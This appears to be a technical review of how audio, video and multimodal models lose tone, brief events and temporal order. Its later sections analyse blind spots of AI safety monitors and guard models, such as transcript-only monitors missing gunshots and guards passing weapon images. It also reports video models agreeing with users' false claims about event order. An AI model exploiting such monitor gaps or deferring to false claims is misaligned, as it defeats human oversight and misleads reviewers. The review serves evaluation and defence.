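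Training only the connector didn't help Qwen2-Audio answer questions about tone. Koduru and colleagues trained the connector to make style easy to read from its output and content hard to read. A classifier on that output then identified style with 93.3% accuracy, but the model's accuracy on questions about tone fell slightly, from 19.7% to 18.0%. This training didn't reward correct text from the language model, so it's a poor test of what a better connector could do. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that training only the connector made a model more likely to follow written text over speech when the two conflicted, while training the language model made it less likely to.

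### When the voice and the words disagree

The recordings with matched sentences test tone on its own. In ordinary speech, the words can also suggest the wrong emotion. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) found that four models relied mainly on the words in such cases.

Some of these errors occur even though the model has the right answer available. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five audio models recordings together with written text that contradicted them, then removed the text and kept the audio the same. In 64.1% of the cases, the model had preferred the text's answer but switched to the audio-supported answer once the text was gone. In these cases, the encoder had therefore supplied enough information, and the text had overridden it.

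Even an accurate transcript can make a model worse at identifying emotion in a voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on emotional voices speaking neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock". Qwen2.5-Omni identified 34.0% of the emotions from the audio alone, but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript, so the effect depends on the model. The larger and newer Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 29.3% from audio alone, lower than Qwen2.5-Omni, which gives no sign that size solves the problem.

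Newer models still have trouble when words and tone of voice conflict. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 and other models on acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. They estimated the emotion of the words and of the voice separately and used the distance between the two to measure conflict. When the models received audio, they were more likely to make errors as conflict increased in all three sets. Classifiers trained on the same estimates were less likely to make errors as conflict increased. Jing and Laban interpret this as a sign that the models combine the evidence badly. But the estimates came from separate tools, so the classifier results can't show what gpt-audio-1.5's own encoder preserves.

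Peng, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of Whisper's frozen encoder, using ordinary emotional speech. It scored 84.5% on ESD but 47.3% on their synthetic recordings, in which tone and words conflict. Much of that drop may come from unfamiliar recordings rather than from the encoder losing tone, because the classifier also scored only 50.5% on Emo-Emilia, another set it hadn't trained on, which has no deliberate conflicts. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 70.6% on Emo-Emilia to 34.7% on the conflicting recordings, so conflict seems to hurt the full model much more. Adding features from a second audio network raised the Whisper-based classifier's score to 59.4%, which suggests that the original classifier missed some of the tone.

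### Screams, sirens and gunshots

Engineers have long built dedicated detectors for screams, gunshots and breaking glass, and *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes several of them. There is much less evidence on whether general audio models detect such sounds.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) tested models on wordless recordings of sounds such as gunfire, distress, forced entry, struggles and crashes. Gemini 3 classified 74.9% correctly and GPT-Audio 72.0%, compared with 87.6% for the paper's own system, which includes a dedicated sound detector. These figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives only 57.3% for Gemini 3 and 45.2% for GPT-Audio on the same set, although both measures should depend only on the sound. The prompt asked the general models who was speaking and whether the content was safe, but not what sounds they detected, whereas the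 dedicated detector had been trained on sounds of these kinds. The comparison therefore shows that a system with a dedicated detector outperforms general models given this prompt, but not that the general models can't recognise gunfire.

In *SCENEBench*, Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026) played environmental sounds underneath conversation and asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to describe the audio. The models seldom mentioned the background sound, but they did markedly better when asked about it directly. In a sample of wrong descriptions, 75% transcribed the speech and left out the sound entirely. The question usually doesn't reach the encoder, so when a direct question produced the right answer, the encoder's output must already have contained the sound.

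Another test used sounds that grew louder or quieter, as when a siren approaches or moves away. GPT-4o mentioned the correct movement in 11.0% of its descriptions. Allowing a direct question raised this to 49.0%, though some of the gain may come from guessing, because there were only three patterns. Models recognised crying more easily when they chose from a list of five vocal sounds. GPT-4o identified it 72.1% of the time and Audio-Flamingo-3 90.7%.

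None of these studies probed an encoder for a scream or a gunshot, so for most missed danger sounds, we can't tell whether the encoder lost them or the language model didn't use them.

### Monitoring only the transcript

Some monitors convert speech to text and check only the text. A panicked "The emergency exit is blocked" then reads the same as a bored one, and a gunshot between two sentences disappears. By the data-processing inequality, a larger language model can't recover the tone or the gunshot from a plain transcript.

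A transcript is often enough when the policy concerns the words themselves. In *AudioGuard*, a small language model that read only transcripts was 93.6% accurate at judging whether the content was safe in the main set of speech recordings. But it can't tell a joking "Go to hell!" from a threat unless the surrounding conversation makes the difference clear.

Language models can use tone when it is described in text. Peng and Nuchged tested three models on ESD, and the models labelled 13% to 21% of the emotions correctly from the transcript and 96% to 99% with a written cue about tone. A transcript with labels such as "(whispering)" or "(gunshot)" could therefore give a monitor much of the information it lacks, if the system adding the labels is accurate. Kang and colleagues similarly run a sound detector alongside the transcript check.

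Giving a model the recording instead of the transcript may change little if the model still bases its answers on the words. Qwen2-Audio received the full audio of every whisper but identified only about one in 85 of them. Before relying on an audio monitor, including a guard model that accepts audio, an operator should test it on the same sentence spoken in several tones, and on the same conversation with and without a background scream.

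## Where do video models lose events and their order?

Video models lose many brief events before the encoder runs, because it receives only some of the frames. Even when the frames show an event, models often misjudge what happened or in what order. Studies reach different conclusions about whether the encoder, the connector or the language model loses the order, in large part because their probes work differently.

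### The chance of catching an event

Suppose a system takes frames Δ seconds apart, starting at a random moment. The chance that at least one frame falls within an event lasting d seconds is

P = min(1, d/Δ).

Many open models cap the number of frames, so the gap between frames grows with the length of the video. *DIVE WITH GRT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) lists caps of 32 frames for LLaVA-OneVision and 8 for Video-LLaVA. In a ten-minute video, 32 evenly spaced frames are 18.75 seconds apart, so the chance of catching a 1.5-second event is 1.5 / 18.75 = 8%.

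| Frames from ten minutes | Gap | Chance for a 1.5-second event | Chance for a half-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 seconds | 2% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 18.75 seconds | 8% | 2.7% |
| 64 | 9.4 seconds | 16% | 5.3% |
| 600 | 1 second | 100% | 50% |

A single frame of a hand on a shoulder could show a shove or a greeting, and telling them apart may take two frames from the event itself. A system must sample four frames per second to be sure of capturing two frames of a half-second shove. At that rate, an hour of footage has 14,400 frames, or 8.3 million visual tokens at 576 per frame.

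To tell which of two events came first, a model usually needs frames that show both. If 32 frames are sampled evenly from a ten-minute video, they are 18.75 seconds apart, and the chance that one of them shows a given 1.5-second event is 8%. The chance of catching two such events is 0.64%, if the time between them is random relative to the frame spacing. When the frames miss an event but show its aftermath, such as broken glass, the model may be able to tell that something happened, but not who threw the bottle. If the event left no trace in the frames, no later stage can recover it, by the data-processing inequality.

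The formula fits an experiment in *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 24-second synthetic videos at one frame per second and asked it to count events. Gemini reliably counted up to 12 changes of state when they came at most once per second, but only up to two at 1.5 changes per second. Each state lasts until the next change, so at one change per second every state appears in at least one frame. At 1.5 per second, a state lasts 0.67 seconds and has only a two-thirds chance of appearing in a frame. Gemini could not reliably count even a single blink, which leaves no lasting change for the next frame to show.

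### Agreeing with claims about missed events

Someone reviewing an incident may state a conclusion, such as "the man in red swung first", and ask the model to confirm it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, tested how nine open models respond to such claims. They inserted two action clips, each 1.8 to 4.5 seconds long, into an unrelated background video and sampled 16 frames, 5 to 11 seconds apart. They shifted the starting point of the sampling so that the frames included either both clips or neither. They also swapped the clips in a second version of each video, so the same claim about their order was true of one version and false of the other.

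When the frames missed both clips, the two versions gave the models identical input, so the models necessarily accepted true and false claims equally often. They had to choose one of two orders, so a model with no bias towards the user would have agreed with the user's claim about half the time. InternVL3 agreed 59% of the time, and the other eight models agreed 83% to 98% of the time.

When the frames included both clips and the user made no claim, five of the models could usually tell the order. The other four models' accuracy was close to chance.

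| Model | Correct order without a claim | Accepts a false claim | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a claim when the frames miss both clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 83% | 87% | 99% | 96% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 26% | 77% | 59% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76% | 93% | 98% | 95% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73% | 82% | 95% | 92% |

Molmo2 was the best at identifying the order of events but still accepted 87% of false claims. Only InternVL3's response to a claim depended strongly on what the frames showed. Better frame sampling would therefore help InternVL3 resist false claims, but it would do little for the other four models unless they also learned to rely less on what the user says.

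A video model can get the order of two events wrong more often when its frames show only one of them than when they show neither. LLaVA-OneVision gave the right order about 75% of the time when the frames showed only the earlier clip, but about 28% of the time when they showed only the later one. It seems to default to placing the visible event first. Such a model could report that a fall came before the shove that caused it if the shove happened between two frames.

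Cao and colleagues propose a check that doesn't use the user's claim. The model estimates the probability that A came before B, once with the frames in their original order and once with them reversed. The check subtracts the second probability from the first and averages the difference over several sets of frames. If the model answers without using the frame order, the two probabilities are the same and the average is near zero. The system then takes more frames or declines to answer. The five models that could read order answered for 47% to 85% of the videos, and 92% to 100% of those answers were right. The check only works for questions whose answer flips when the video is reversed, so it wouldn't help a monitor decide whether a shove occurred.

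### Events that the frames do show

More frames don't always help, even when they include the event. Cao and colleagues lengthened the videos and added frames at the same spacing, so the frames still included both clips. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy in identifying the clips' order fell from 76% with 16 frames to near 50% with 24. Molmo2's fell more slowly, from about 90% with 8 frames to 79% with 64. The two important frames evidently become harder to use as more irrelevant ones are added.

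Baskar and colleagues found that denser sampling had a limited benefit. Raising the rate from one frame per second to four increased Gemini's accuracy at counting a ball's bounces from 19.6% to 29.3%. Using frames centred on the bounces increased it to 68.6%, but the researchers acknowledge that Gemini may have inferred the count from the number of frames.

Models show a similar pattern on natural videos. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions that depend on brief events. In a sample they timed, 87.7% of the events lasted at most a second. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right option under several orderings of the options. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, and most open models scored below 25%. Denser sampling helped some models, but many errors remained on questions for which human reviewers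 judged the sampled frames sufficient.

### Is the video playing forwards or backwards?

Researchers test where models lose the order of events after sampling by asking them whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards. A reversed clip has the same frames as the original, so a model can answer only by using their order. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, using clips from an earlier study of human vision in which ten viewers misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones. The benchmark leaves out back-and-forth motion, which looks plausible in both directions. On the remaining clips, people scored 89.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9% and GPT-4o 52.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

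In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to compare video-centric encoders, which relate frames to one another, with frame-centric ones, which process frames mostly one at a time. For each encoder, they trained an attentive probe on about 169,000 other clips, half of them reversed, with 16 frames per clip.

| Encoder | Type | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
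| V-JEPA-H | Video-centric | 88.8% |
| V-JEPA-L | Video-centric | 85.0% |
| InternVideo2, before language alignment | Video-centric | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after language alignment | Video-centric | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | Frame-centric | 50.7% |
| DINOv2 | Frame-centric | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL's encoder | Frame-centric | 49.5% |

V-JEPA learns by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of a video. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) also found that this kind of training makes an encoder sensitive to playback direction. When a clip was reversed, V-JEPA 2's vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 to the originals, compared with 0.85 for VideoPrism, an encoder with contrastive training. VideoPrism's vectors may still encode the direction despite their higher similarity.

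### Why InternVideo2 drops to chance

InternVideo2 first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of videos. A second stage, called language alignment, uses CLIP-style training to match videos to their captions. This training does little to make the encoder record whether a video plays forwards or backwards, because almost all videos on the web play forwards. The encoder still has to represent some order, because "opening a door" and "closing a door" need different vectors.

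Han and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to see where the direction disappears. Accuracy starts near chance in both versions of the encoder and rises quickly from the 5th layer. In the version without language alignment, it is close to human level by the 15th layer and stays high. In the aligned version, it falls sharply after the 25th layer and reaches chance at the last. A larger aligned encoder, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, peaks higher but also ends near chance.

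The aligned encoder may still carry information about direction despite the probe's 49.5%. When Han and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model and trained the combination on the task, it reached 73.1%. If the connector received the same last-layer vectors as the probe, those vectors must contain a good deal of information about direction. Language alignment would then have only made the direction harder to extract.

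### Connectors that keep time

InternVideo2 encodes each clip as 4,096 vectors, one for each of 16 × 16 patches at 16 time steps. Han and colleagues compared three ways to condense these vectors. A Q-Former summarises them with learned queries. A time-compressed connector averages neighbouring time steps and keeps more detail in each picture. A time-preserving connector keeps all 16 time steps and averages neighbouring patches instead. Han and colleagues froze the encoder and trained each connector from scratch, along with small adjustments to the language model.

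| Connector | Visual tokens | Encoder before alignment | Encoder after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 256 or 1,024 | Near 50% | Near 50% |
| Time-compressed | 256 | 78.8% | 63.9% |
| Time-preserving | 256 | 92.0% | 68.2% |
| Time-compressed | 1,024 | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| Time-preserving | 1,024 | 95.1% | 73.1% |

Keeping the time steps separate raised the unaligned encoder's score by 13 points with 256 tokens but by only about three points with 1,024, so some of the benefit comes from making better use of a small number of tokens.

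Han and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former disrupts information about time. Each of its output tokens can mix patches from every moment of the clip, so the tokens no longer follow the order of the video. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attentive probe also condenses all the patches with a learned query, yet it correctly identified the direction from the same unaligned encoder 81.1% of the time. Such a summary can retain direction if it is trained directly to do so. The Q-Former was trained through the language model's answers in a single pass over the data, and it may not have learned to keep direction. Longer training, or first training the Q-Former to classify direction, would test this.

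The final system combined the unaligned InternVideo2 encoder, a time-preserving connector with 1,024 tokens and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Trained on about a million general examples plus questions about forward and reversed clips, it scored 98.1%. The same system trained without those questions scored 50.7%, so a suitable encoder and connector were not enough. With the aligned encoder and the full training, the score was 82.6%.

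The system beat people on this task, but unlike them it had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled clips. Training on direction also helped only modestly with other questions, raising average scores on TVBench, a broader test of temporal understanding, by 0.1 to 1.3 points across four versions of the system. Han and colleagues also show a TVBench error that no encoder or connector could fix, because the 16 frames missed the decisive moment.

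### Two results for the same encoder

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* also probed an encoder from the Qwen2.5-VL family but reached a different conclusion about direction.

| | Han and colleagues | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Training clips | About 169,000 | 2,200 |
| Test clips | 424, about 3 seconds long, from a separate benchmark | 400, 5 to 15 seconds long, from the same sources as the training clips |
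| Input to the encoder probe | One weighted sum over all tokens | The average of each time slot, in order |
| Accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | 50.7% | 73.1% |
| Main location of the loss | Frame-centric encoders, language alignment and Q-Formers | Late layers of the language model |

The different clips may explain some of the gap, but the probes probably explain most of it. Suppose an encoder processes every frame separately and produces the vectors x_1, …, x_T. As Han and colleagues describe it, their probe computes

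Σ_t α(x_t) W x_t,

where the weight α depends on the content of a vector but not on its time. Playing the clip backwards rearranges the terms and leaves the sum unchanged. The probe must give the same answer for both versions, so it is right about exactly one of them. DINOv2's score of 50.0% therefore follows from the design of the test.

The REVEAL study used a linear probe with separate weights for each time slot, which computes

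Σ_t w_t · x_t.

This probe can compute the direction itself. If one number in each vector measures how full a glass is, the probe can subtract the first value from the last and get a positive result when the glass fills and a negative one when it empties, even though the encoder never compared the two moments.

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder barely compares frames. It merges them in pairs, but the REVEAL study found that the filters for the two frames are almost identical (cosine similarity 0.996), so the merging mostly averages them. It also found no attention between different pairs at any of the encoder's 32 layers. Most of the 73.1% must therefore come from the probe's own comparison of time slots. The two studies' encoder results are compatible because the ordered sequence of vectors contains enough information to work out direction, even though each vector contains almost none.

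### Can the language model work out the order?

A language model also receives the frames in order, so it could make the same comparison as the REVEAL probe. *Causality Matters* (2025) found that reordering the frames affected video models more than changing their position encodings. It attributes this to causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, so later tokens can accumulate information about what came before.

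The REVEAL probes in the early layers of the language model support this account. They were right about two thirds of the time, though each received only the last visual token and could not compare time slots itself. The language model had therefore already combined information from several frames.

By layer 26, accuracy at the same token had fallen to 53%. The REVEAL study interprets this drop as the language model overriding the direction with its expectations about how events normally unfold, but the probes don't establish that. The model forms its answer at the end of the prompt, and it may already have moved the direction from the last visual token to the words of the prompt. In image models, the visual positions also become less useful in late layers, even when the model has used their contents. The prompt also asked only for a description of the video, a task that hardly depends on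 tracking direction. A better test would be to ask "Is this clip playing backwards?", probe the end of the prompt, and then patch the state there.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano reported no anomaly when shown a reversed video of water being poured. Their expectations about pouring may have overridden what the video showed, but a model that never detected which way the video was playing would give the same answer.

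Training results are mixed. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on forward and reversed clips with its encoder frozen, and it still scored 49.3%. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that a different training method, ArrowRL, gave Qwen2-VL-7B a 21.0% gain on deciding which of two segments plays in reverse. A frame-centric encoder therefore makes direction harder to learn, but not impossible.

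### Combining evidence from several frames

Sometimes no single frame shows enough to answer the question. The REVEAL study blacked out most of each frame and revealed different vertical strips in turn, so that several frames together showed the whole scene. On questions about the order of events, people's accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 74% to 8% when the model could also answer that the video was insufficient.

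A simpler test used still images cut into quarters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% when the quarters appeared one after another as a video and 76% when they appeared together in a grid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%, and people scored 84% and 96%. The study attributes Qwen2.5-VL's lower video score to its encoder, which can't relate one frame pair to another. But the model's language model can attend to all the frames, so it may have received every quarter and failed to combine them.

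The study also classifies camera motion as information that the encoder never captures. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder correctly distinguished zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right only 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the probe averaged each time slot over the whole picture, discarding the positions needed to detect a pan. In the synthetic clips, whatever left the picture on one side came back on the other, so a pan in either direction would hardly change the average. An attentive probe with access to position and time would be a fairer test.

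A larger language model didn't help Qwen2.5-VL detect temporal anomalies in video. One study inserted spatial anomalies, such as a pasted-in car, and temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or a sudden cut. As the model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, its detection rate rose from 19.3% to 56.2% for spatial anomalies but stayed just under 3% for temporal ones. People detected 97% of the temporal anomalies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, detected 30.6%.

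## What do multimodal safety monitors miss?

Some guard models pass almost every image in a category such as weapons, and hazard monitors often miss minor accidents and broken safety rules. A monitor may recognise every object in a scene and still misclassify the scene because of what it was trained to flag or how it weighs the evidence, so these failures don't prove that its perception is at fault. A high detection rate is also not proof of accurate perception, since a monitor can achieve one by flagging almost everything.

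### Guard models on pictures alone

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen models, including three versions of its own SingGuard model, whether pictures shown without accompanying text were safe. The pictures came from UnsafeBench, which covers many kinds of harm, and from five other test sets covering sexual images, hateful memes, weapons, crime scenes and violence.

They scored the models with F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe):

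F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard that catches nothing scores 0. The table shows six of the fifteen models.

| Model | UnsafeBench | Sexual images | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
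| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety monitor from Meta, scored 0.0025 on weapons and 0.1875 on violence. If all its alarms were correct, it caught about one weapon picture in 800 and one violent picture in ten. It misses almost all weapon pictures, but you can't tell this from its average score of 0.47 over the six sets.

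Bai and colleagues call hateful memes the hardest set for every model, but in their results memes were not the lowest-scoring set for any of the fifteen models. UnsafeBench was the lowest for twelve. SingGuard's high scores partly reflect its training, which included pictures from the same kinds of sources as the tests. The violence set may also be too easy, since another guard, LLaVAShield, also got a perfect score on it.

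### Can Llama Guard 3 Vision see a weapon?

Llama Guard 3 Vision can clearly use some visual information, because it scored 0.83 on sexual images without any text. Its score near zero might still suggest that it can't see weapons.

The guard's results also depend on how researchers run it. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested it on three sets of pictures, including UnsafeBench, and it labelled every picture safe. Its F1 on UnsafeBench was therefore 0, compared with 0.43 in Bai and colleagues' test. If both teams used the same version of the guard and the same pictures, the difference must come from the instructions, the image processing or how they read the answers. Bai and colleagues counted answers without a clear verdict as wrong, so some of the low scores may reflect formatting problems.

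Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the guard's purpose, which is to check conversations about images. The weapon pictures come from object-detection datasets, where an ordinary photograph of a pistol counts as a positive example. A guard trained to detect whether a user wants help with a crime could recognise the pistol and still not flag the photograph.

Neither team prompted the guard to describe the pictures. A simple test would start by asking the general model that Llama Guard 3 Vision was built from whether each picture contains a weapon. If it can't tell, the next step is to probe the encoder. If it can, researchers could give the guard the same pictures with a sentence such as "This image shows a pistol". If the guard still answers "safe", it doesn't classify a pistol as a violation. If the sentence changes the verdict to "unsafe", the guard does classify pistols as violations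 but doesn't base its verdict on what the picture shows.

The F1 scores on UnsafeBench also need a baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 Vision called every picture safe and was 61.9% accurate, so 38.1% of the pictures must be unsafe. A guard that flagged every picture would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.381, for an F1 of 0.55. Seven of the fifteen models in Bai and colleagues' test scored below that, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models may still be more useful than a guard that flags everything, but their F1 scores aren't evidence of that.

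### What newer guards do better

Zhu and colleagues built OmniGuard, which checks text, images, video and audio, by training the general model Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples with safety labels and written explanations. On UnsafeBench, the 7-billion-parameter version raised F1 from 47.3% to 72.2% and accuracy from 67.8% to 81.1%. Given that 38.1% of the pictures are unsafe, these figures imply that the share of unsafe pictures missed fell from about 62% to 36%.

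Most of the improvement came from the labels. Training on labels alone raised the model's average F1 across three image benchmarks from 56.3% to 74.0%, and adding the explanations raised it to 75.2%. This fits the idea that general models perceive more than they flag because they haven't learned what counts as a violation. It doesn't prove it, because the training adjusted all of the model's parameters and may have improved the encoder too.

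OmniGuard's video scores are harder to trust. The 3-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 92.3% and an accuracy of 82.0% on SafeWatch-Bench, a video safety test. On a single yes-or-no test, F1 can't exceed 90.1% when accuracy is 82.0%, so at least one of the figures is wrong or averages several subsets.

OmniGuard's two audio tests leave out much of what a recording can contain. One uses toxic speech, and the other uses written prompts that software read aloud. A variant of OmniGuard trained without text did worse on the spoken prompts, which suggests that this test mainly measures how well the guard handles the words. Neither test shows whether OmniGuard would detect a frightened voice or a gunshot.

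Guards can also miss harm because they don't apply a new rule. Bai and colleagues wrote 500 examples in which content that was safe under the usual policy broke a newly added rule. Qwen3-VL-8B classified 38.0% of them as unsafe, and SingGuard classified 57.0% as unsafe when it checked each rule in writing before answering. A company that adds a rule to its policy therefore can't assume that the guard will enforce it, even if the guard can detect the forbidden item.

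### How accuracy hides missed harm

Suppose a fraction π of n pictures is harmful, and a guard misses a fraction m of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the safe ones. The number of harmful pictures that get through is n × π × m. The guard's accuracy is

1 − [πm + (1 − π)f].

When harm is rare, π is small and accuracy depends almost entirely on f. Missing more harmful pictures hardly lowers it.

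Results from SingGuard-Bench, which Bai and colleagues released with their guard, provide realistic values. Its image part has 40,663 pictures, 10,697 of them unsafe. Qwen3-VL-8B judged 84.7% of the pictures correctly but missed 49.6% of the unsafe ones. SingGuard-8B judged 88.0% correctly and missed 3.9% of the unsafe ones. Their precision scores imply that Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly flagged 3.0% of the safe pictures and SingGuard-8B wrongly flagged 14.9%.

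The table applies the two models' error rates to a hypothetical platform that receives a million pictures a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

| Guard | Harmful pictures missed per day | False alarms per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 496 | 30,200 | 96.9% |
| SingGuard-8B | 39 | 148,700 | 85.1% |

Accuracy is highest for the guard that misses the most harmful pictures and lowest for the one that misses the fewest. SingGuard-8B isn't an obvious choice either, because reviewers would have to check about 156 flagged pictures to find each harmful one. In practice there would probably be fewer false alarms, since the safe pictures in this benchmark deal with sensitive subjects and are easier to mistake for harmful ones than, for example, holiday photographs.

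A guard with a low overall miss rate can still miss an entire kind of harm. If 20 of the 1,000 harmful pictures show weapons, a guard that misses only those 20 has a miss rate of 2%. An operator therefore needs the miss rate for each kind of harm and the false-alarm rate on pictures like those the platform receives.

### Accidents at home

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could warn of accidents caused by household robots. The researchers made 438 videos with a video generator and a physics simulator. The models watched ten frames per second, in two-second windows, and had to identify when the danger began. The table shows when the warnings came, as shares of all the videos.

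| Model | Before the robot moved towards the danger | Between that moment and the impact | After the impact or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 32.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 23.5% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.0% | 35.6% | 17.4% |

Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 93.6% of the videos, but usually before anything dangerous had begun. Every video shows something hazardous, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a detection rate of 100%. The early warnings are the only evidence of how these models would behave around a robot working safely.

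Pu and colleagues also tried to separate missed objects from faulty reasoning. They counted an omission when a model called the scene safe and its explanation left out a key object. In the least severe accidents, the omission rate was 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. These figures appear to be shares of all videos at that severity level, not of the errors. Reasoning errors were more common in the most severe accidents, reaching 17.2% for one of the Qwen3 models.

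The contrast partly follows from the definitions. Pu and colleagues counted omissions only in scenes where the danger was visible or depended on a physical property, such as a hot surface, and reasoning errors only in scenes with a hidden or delayed danger. If a larger share of severe accidents involve hidden dangers, reasoning errors will rise with severity even if the models see and reason equally well at every level of severity.

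An omission doesn't prove the model failed to see the object. Audio models often left a background sound out of their descriptions but could identify it when asked, and a video model may do the same with a chair. Asking each model to list the objects in every scene, and then to say whether the scene is dangerous, would better separate the two kinds of error.

Two of the published examples look like different failures. In one, a robot drove into a chair while a small Qwen3 model described it as stationary. In the other, a robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave. GPT-5.1 named both objects and noted how gently the robot moved, but didn't recognise that heating a sealed container can make it explode. A sharper picture might help with the first failure but not the second.

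### A fast monitor and a slow one

Pu and colleagues then built HD-Guard, which combines two models. A small one, MiniCPM-o 4.5, labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once. A yellow label raises the sampling rate from one frame per second to five and sends three frames to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which decides whether there is a danger. Meanwhile, the small model keeps monitoring and can still stop the robot.

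HD-Guard warned between the first dangerous movement and the impact in 42.7% of the videos, a higher share than any model in the table above. It warned too early in only 24.9%, and after the impact or not at all in the other 32.2%. HD-Guard scored 24.9 out of 100 on a measure that rewards timely warnings, compared with 17.8 for its small model alone and 28.4 for InternVL3.5-8B.

HD-Guard never raised an alarm in 13.5% of the videos, yet its reported error rates are much lower. Omissions fell to 0.5% in scenes with visible dangers, and reasoning errors fell to zero in scenes with hidden ones. The way these errors are defined may explain the gap. The small model has to describe the nearest obstacle in every frame, so its explanation will rarely leave out the dangerous object. If it names the object in a scene with a visible danger but still calls the scene safe, the mistake counts as neither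 an omission nor a reasoning error.

Some of the successful detections are also doubtful. In one video, a robot waters a plant and spills water on a radio. The small model raised a red alert because it mistook the pouring for a spill. It would probably do the same when a robot waters a plant correctly, but the benchmark has no safe videos to test this. The larger model took 7.1 seconds and concluded that the scene was safe. The small model's alert came 0.27 seconds before the impact, but because of delays elsewhere in the system, the robot stopped more than a second after the impact.

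### Hazards on building sites

Many hazards on a building site come from something missing, such as a guardrail or a warning sign. A monitor can correctly identify everything in the picture and still fail to detect such a hazard if it hasn't learned the rule that requires the absent item.

Cui, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,000 inspection photographs from Chinese building sites for *SAFEBUILD-BENCH*, with labels from safety experts. In one task, models choose the main hazard from four similar options. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate at 55.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. In the other task, models describe the hazard or say that there is none, and a GPT-4o judge scores the answers.

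Qwen3-VL-4B failed the description task on 44.4% of the 1,114 photographs, and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, failed on 27.3%. The two models failed in different ways, and the table shows each kind of failure as a share of all the photographs.

| Failure | Qwen3-VL-4B | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported no hazard where there was one | 31% | At most 5% |
| Named the wrong hazard | 9% | 14% |
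| Raised a false alarm in a safe scene | At most 4% | 8% |

Kimi K2.5 seldom overlooked a hazard completely, but it often warned about the wrong one. If an inspector responds by straightening a pile of planks and leaves the scaffold without a guardrail, the real hazard remains. Cui and colleagues count such a warning as a failure, which a score based only on whether the model raised an alarm would miss.

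Cui and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their size, but results from the Qwen3-VL family only partly support this. The model with 4 billion parameters correctly identified the hazard, or its absence, in 55.8% of photographs, compared with 42.2% for the 8-billion model and 62.1% for the 235-billion model. None of these results shows where the models lose the information, because the researchers didn't probe the encoders or ask the models about individual objects.

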